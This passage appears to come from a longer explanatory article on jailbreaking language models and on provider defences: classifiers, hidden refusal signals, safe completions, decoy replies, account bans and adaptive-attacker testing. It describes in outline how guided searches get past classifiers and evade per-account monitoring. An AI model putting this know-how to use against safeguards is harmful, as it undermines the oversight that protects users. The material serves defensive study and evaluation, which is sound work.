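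That comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the technique can do. A method that gets Fable 5 to find easy vulnerabilities might also get it to find difficult ones that no other public model can, and only a test on difficult ones would show whether it does. Anthropic states that the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities, but the comparison it describes covers only the vulnerabilities in the report. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in the outcome, though it cites government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards and, by its account, considered both extremely strong.

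Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic said at the time that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

A second argument, also in June, was about what counts as a jailbreak. Within days of the launch, a security researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards by manipulating prompts. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had not bypassed the safety classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026). Both claims could be true, because a model can give an answer that its training should have prevented on a subject the classifiers don't cover.

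### Scoring severity

To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the results:

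- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Assessors can raise the resulting level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

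Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

By this standard, Amazon's technique would probably be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models captures everything the technique can do. The scale is thus based on Anthropic's position that a jailbreak matters only if it gives attackers something new. This is reasonable, but it makes the whole score depend on measuring capability gain correctly. A company that scores jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to test the technique on easy problems, where other models do just as well. An outside assessor with access to the unrestricted model could instead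 look for the hardest task that the technique unlocks.

The draft doesn't fit automated searches very well. In its earlier outline of the scale, Anthropic proposed a low score for ease of weaponisation if a jailbreak needs skilled prompting and many retries. But a program can do the retrying, so a prompt that works once in 100 tries may take hardly more human effort than one that works every time. The effort of finding a prompt counts only toward discoverability, and that score goes to its maximum once someone publishes the result. A universal jailbreak that took hundreds of thousands of queries to find could be rated more severe as soon as it is published, even if the prompt and the model stay the same.

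## What providers can do to the search

A feedback-guided search works only if some prompts succeed, the replies show which prompts came closest, the attacker's judge scores those replies correctly, and the attacker can keep sending queries. Providers can interfere with each of these conditions, but doing so usually makes the service somewhat worse for ordinary customers.

### Making success rarer

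Safety training and safeguard classifiers both lower the chance that any prompt succeeds, which can leave a search with nothing to select.

Anthropic has published detailed tests of its classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for every item on the list. The researchers produced more examples by translating these, rewording them and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques. They used the examples to train one classifier to read prompts and another to estimate, after each token of a reply, whether the whole reply would be harmful. To cover a new danger, they can change the list and generate new examples.

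In Anthropic's test of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added. The set included many of the most effective known attacks, so safety training alone would block a larger share of ordinary attempts. The attacks were written in advance, so the test doesn't show how well the classifiers would stop an attacker who learned from each block.

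Tests with people come closer to that. In a private contest with a prize of up to $15,000, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to jailbreak a prototype. None got answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats. Four of them got through all eight questions, all in the last two days, one with a fully universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one.

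The participants learned from an automated grader whether each answer was detailed enough, but a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out.

An improved version of these classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance. Cunningham and colleagues then compared the older design with three newer ones. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

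| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Linear probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

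The clearest improvement is the reduction in compute. Anthropic estimates that the last design uses about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The company also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the original study to 0.05%, but the drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for the older design.

The gain in security is harder to establish because the vulnerabilities were so rare. If the last design had been no better than the oldest, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. It is more encouraging that they found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours, since they had found four against the oldest design. But they had also found none against the third design, and experts outside the contest later did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The UK AI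 Security Institute's one-bit attack has also bypassed two deployed classifiers.

For most customers, a refusal rate of 0.05% means one blocked request in 2,000. Scientists probably face a higher rate, because Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Adding layers helps if they make different mistakes. Timm and colleagues recommend screening the prompt, the reasoning and the reply independently. Cunningham and colleagues' results support this. The probe's errors overlapped less with a separate classifier's errors than two separate classifiers' errors did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also let through fewer attacks than combining two classifiers.

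### Revealing less

Most large providers already withhold raw reasoning, and some withhold token probabilities. Kaneko and Baldwin provide the best evidence for doing so, since their attacks needed far fewer queries when either was visible. When providers withhold this information, developers lose a measure of the model's confidence and a way to see why it went wrong. Attackers may also find another signal to guide their search, as Zhang, Ding and colleagues did by asking the target model to compare two prompts.

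A provider can also hide which safeguard blocked a request. Suppose one wording in 100 gets past a classifier, one in 100 gets past the model's own training, and an attacker can combine the two. If the API shows which safeguard blocked each prompt, the attacker can work on each safeguard separately and needs about 200 queries on average. If all blocks look the same, the attacker learns something only when a prompt gets past both, which happens about once in 10,000 queries. Real safeguards are less independent than this, but the example shows why Bleichenbacher warned against error messages that distinguish types of failure.

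Anthropic's API distinguishes model refusals from classifier blocks, and Kaneko and Baldwin did not test the effect of hiding this difference.

While replies appear word by word, it would be difficult to hide completely whether the model or the classifier blocked a request, because a reply that stops halfway shows that the model had begun to answer. To conceal that, the provider would have to hold back each reply until the classifier had read all of it, which would make every customer wait longer. Sharma and colleagues designed their classifier to avoid this delay.

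Small errors in the interface can also matter. In the private contest, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced the apparent success to a fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

Uniform refusals would also make mistaken refusals harder to fix. A chemist whose harmless question is blocked wouldn't know whether to reword it, try another model or complain. As a compromise, providers could give the reason only to customers whose identity they have checked.

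### Partial answers instead of refusals

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give what it calls safe completions. Instead of deciding whether to comply or refuse, the model tries to be as helpful as it can without giving dangerous detail. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward used in training as

r = h × s,

where h is how helpful the reply is and s is how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. A dangerous reply earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because it doesn't help.

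To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe replies. However, an automated grader judged it slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illegal activity.

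The failures also became milder. 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers about biology posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% for the older o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe completions may not account for the whole change.

This defence improves the service for ordinary users, but Yuan and colleagues did not test how it affects a search. A partial answer would look like a success to an attacker who checks only for refusal phrases. An attacker with a better judge could get graded feedback that refusals did not provide, because some partial answers contain more detail than others. Tan, Hsu and colleagues built their attack around a judge that scores how much detail an answer contains.

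Explaining a refusal carries a similar risk. The method in *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but adds reasons and safer alternatives, which helps an honest user understand the refusal. But a reason can also show an attacker which false claim to try, as it did for the spammer in the Talos logs.

### Decoy replies

A provider can also send replies that the attacker's judge will wrongly score as successful. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, ProAct, that does this whenever the target refuses. One model detects the refusal and summarises the topic. A second writes a harmless reply that looks like compliance, often a meaningless string presented as encoded instructions. A third checks whether the decoy is convincing and sends it back for revision if it isn't. An automated search that accepts the decoy stops before finding a real jailbreak.

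The table shows average success rates for six target models on 100 HarmBench requests. The DAGR attack favours varied prompts, and the X-Teaming attack uses whole conversations with the target.

| Attack | Without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 28% | 1% |
| TAP | 36% | 2% |
| DAGR | 76% | 18% |
| X-Teaming | 86% | 33% |

ProAct can act only after a refusal, so it does nothing against a prompt that works the first time. This may be why the success rates of the two strongest attacks fell less than those of the others. Zhao and colleagues took the success rates from the attack programs' own reports, which is an odd choice because ProAct is designed to make those reports wrong. They don't explain how they removed the decoys from the count.

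GPT-4.1-mini ran the attacks, judged the replies and wrote the decoys, so the decoys had already passed a check by the kind of judge they had to fool. But they did nearly as well with a stronger judge, averaging 4.52 with GPT-5 and 4.80 with GPT-4.1-mini on a compliance scale of 1 to 5. The attack programs didn't account for decoys. An attacker who knew about them could keep searching after an apparent success.

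Zhao and colleagues argue that ordinary refusals help attackers. Among 100 successful PAIR attacks on an input filter, 12 succeeded at the first step, 36 by the third, 80 by the fourth and all by the fifth. The last figure is uninformative because the sample contains only successes. But 44 attacks succeeded at the fourth step, after the easier requests had dropped out, so the prompts must have improved, although the data don't show that the refusals caused the improvement.

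ProAct did not change the models' scores on a test of how well they follow ordinary instructions. But models rarely refuse such instructions, so the test does not measure how decoys would harm people whose legitimate questions are refused. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose and is wrongly refused knows to look elsewhere, but with ProAct the nurse would get a fake answer designed to look real.

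Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, put the decoys into the model itself, so that they can help even when a jailbreak gets past its refusals. They trained models on pairs of replies to the same harmful request, one useful to an attacker and one that only looks harmful. If s(y) is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to reply y, part of the training minimises

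−log σ(β[s(decoy) − s(harmful) − m]),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, β sets its steepness and m is a margin. The loss shrinks as the decoy becomes more likely than the useful answer. The rest of the training penalises both replies, so a decoy is only the lesser failure.

Simko and colleagues report that in most settings the training reduced jailbreak success and made the remaining successes less useful. They instructed their judge to recognise decoys, which makes this a stricter test than ProAct's. The method forces attackers to pay for a better judge or read the replies themselves. But the researchers warn that rewarding a model for fooling judges could have unintended effects on its behaviour. Decoys of either kind would also mislead outside safety testers, who use the same judges as attackers and would count useless replies as jailbreaks.

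Other systems use decoys over a whole conversation. In *HoneyTrap*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) combined four AI agents that stall, mislead and study a suspected attacker. They report attack success rates 69% lower on average than with earlier defences, on models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and some protection even against an attacker who had adapted to the system. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) offers the user harmless bait over several turns. If the user keeps pursuing the dangerous-looking option, the provider gains evidence of intent that no single message would contain.

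### Monitoring across queries

A provider can see a query-only attacker's failed attempts. After its public demo, Anthropic noted that in normal operation it could look for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate those users and update the classifiers. The demo's participants averaged about 885 chats each. If the classifiers had blocked only half of those chats and Anthropic had banned each account after 20 blocks, the average participant would have lost about 22 accounts.

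A search that gets 5,000 refusals would need 250 accounts under the same rule. A search that succeeds within 20 queries might need only one. More generally, if each query succeeds with probability p and the provider bans an account after 20 refusals, the chance of at least one success before the ban is

1 − (1 − p)^20.

| Success rate per query | Chance of success before the ban | Accounts needed on average |
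|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.9% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 88% | 1.1 |
| 5% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 18% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50 |
| 0.02% | 0.4% | 250 |

A ban therefore does little on its own if the model is easy to jailbreak. The average TAP attack on GPT-4o would have ended before a ban, and so would the ten-query attack by Tan and colleagues, even if every prompt failed. But if better classifiers cut the success rate from 10% to 0.1%, an attacker facing the same ban would need about 50 accounts instead of about one. If half of the 600,000 queries in the UK institute's attack drew refusals, an ordinary attacker would have needed about 15,000 accounts to run it.

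Bans also matter less once the search has produced a reliable universal jailbreak. The attacker then gets few refusals, so the provider has to find the attack another way, such as by reviewing replies after they are sent.

Counting refusals per account misses a search that uses many accounts. Similarity detection compares new prompts with earlier ones across all accounts and flags groups of close variants that keep getting refused. A guided search produces such variants because an altered prompt can keep the success of the original only if it resembles it. The random character changes in best-of-N jailbreaking produce thousands of near copies. Attacker models such as TAP's rewrite the whole prompt, so the provider would have to compare meaning as well as wording. Similarity alone does not prove an attack, because many businesses send the same template thousands of times a day.

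Rate limits slow a search without stopping it. At 100 queries an hour, 5,000 queries take a little over two days. Providers can't set very low limits for everyone, because legitimate software often sends far more than 100 queries an hour.

Identity checks make bans more effective because they make new accounts harder to get. They also take up honest users' time, reduce their privacy, and shut out people without the right documents. During the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic could not reliably check even its users' nationality.

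A ban would affect some honest users more than others. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a typical user would collect 20 blocks after about 40,000 harmless requests. A security researcher with 5% of requests blocked would reach 20 after about 400. A company that sends a million requests a day for its own customers would collect about 500 blocks daily at the 0.05% rate, without any misuse.

This problem is hardest when many people share an account. A reseller or an app may send requests from thousands of people through one account, so the provider sees a single customer with both ordinary and suspicious traffic. Banning the account would cut off everyone using it, but a more lenient rule would give an attacker among them room to search. The provider can ask the reseller to label requests by user, but then depends on the reseller to do so honestly. An attacker can also hide among the ordinary traffic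 of a stolen business account.

An attacker banned by one company can go to another. Timm and colleagues found such large differences between providers that they expect malicious users to look for the weakest model. Unless companies share what they detect, good monitoring by one company mainly protects its own model.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

A defence can look strong because nobody has yet designed an attack for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They chose an attack for each defence and tuned it, using gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or human attackers. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. They checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks weren't exploiting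 flaws in the judge.

Ten of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection, but the two that targeted jailbreaks did no better. RPO, which adds protective text to each prompt, failed against 98% of attacks. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own harmful internal states, failed against all of them. Simko and colleagues built one version of their decoy training on Circuit Breakers and modelled one of their attackers on the reinforcement learning attack that had broken it.

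Four of the defences were filters, and the adaptive search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Combining several filters did not stop it. The search could see each filter's confidence score, which a provider would normally withhold, so these figures don't show what an attacker with one-bit feedback could do. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

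MELON detects prompt injections with a hidden second run of the model. An attack designed with full knowledge of MELON succeeded 95% of the time, and one designed without any knowledge of it still succeeded 76% of the time. Secrecy reduced the success rate but did not stop most attempts, and this result bears on every defence that depends on secrecy, including decoys.

On a selection of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while more than 500 human contest entrants, taken together, succeeded every time. A provider that tests only with automated attacks will therefore miss weaknesses that people can find.

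Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how efficiently. None of the 12 defences counts failed attempts or closes accounts. The UK institute's accounts were exempt from bans, and participants in Anthropic's demo could keep trying for a week against classifiers that never changed. These tests show how well safeguards hold up when attackers face no penalty for failed attempts. To measure the effect of monitoring, a provider would have to leave its bans switched on, tell the testers how the bans work, and count how many accounts the testers lose before they succeed.
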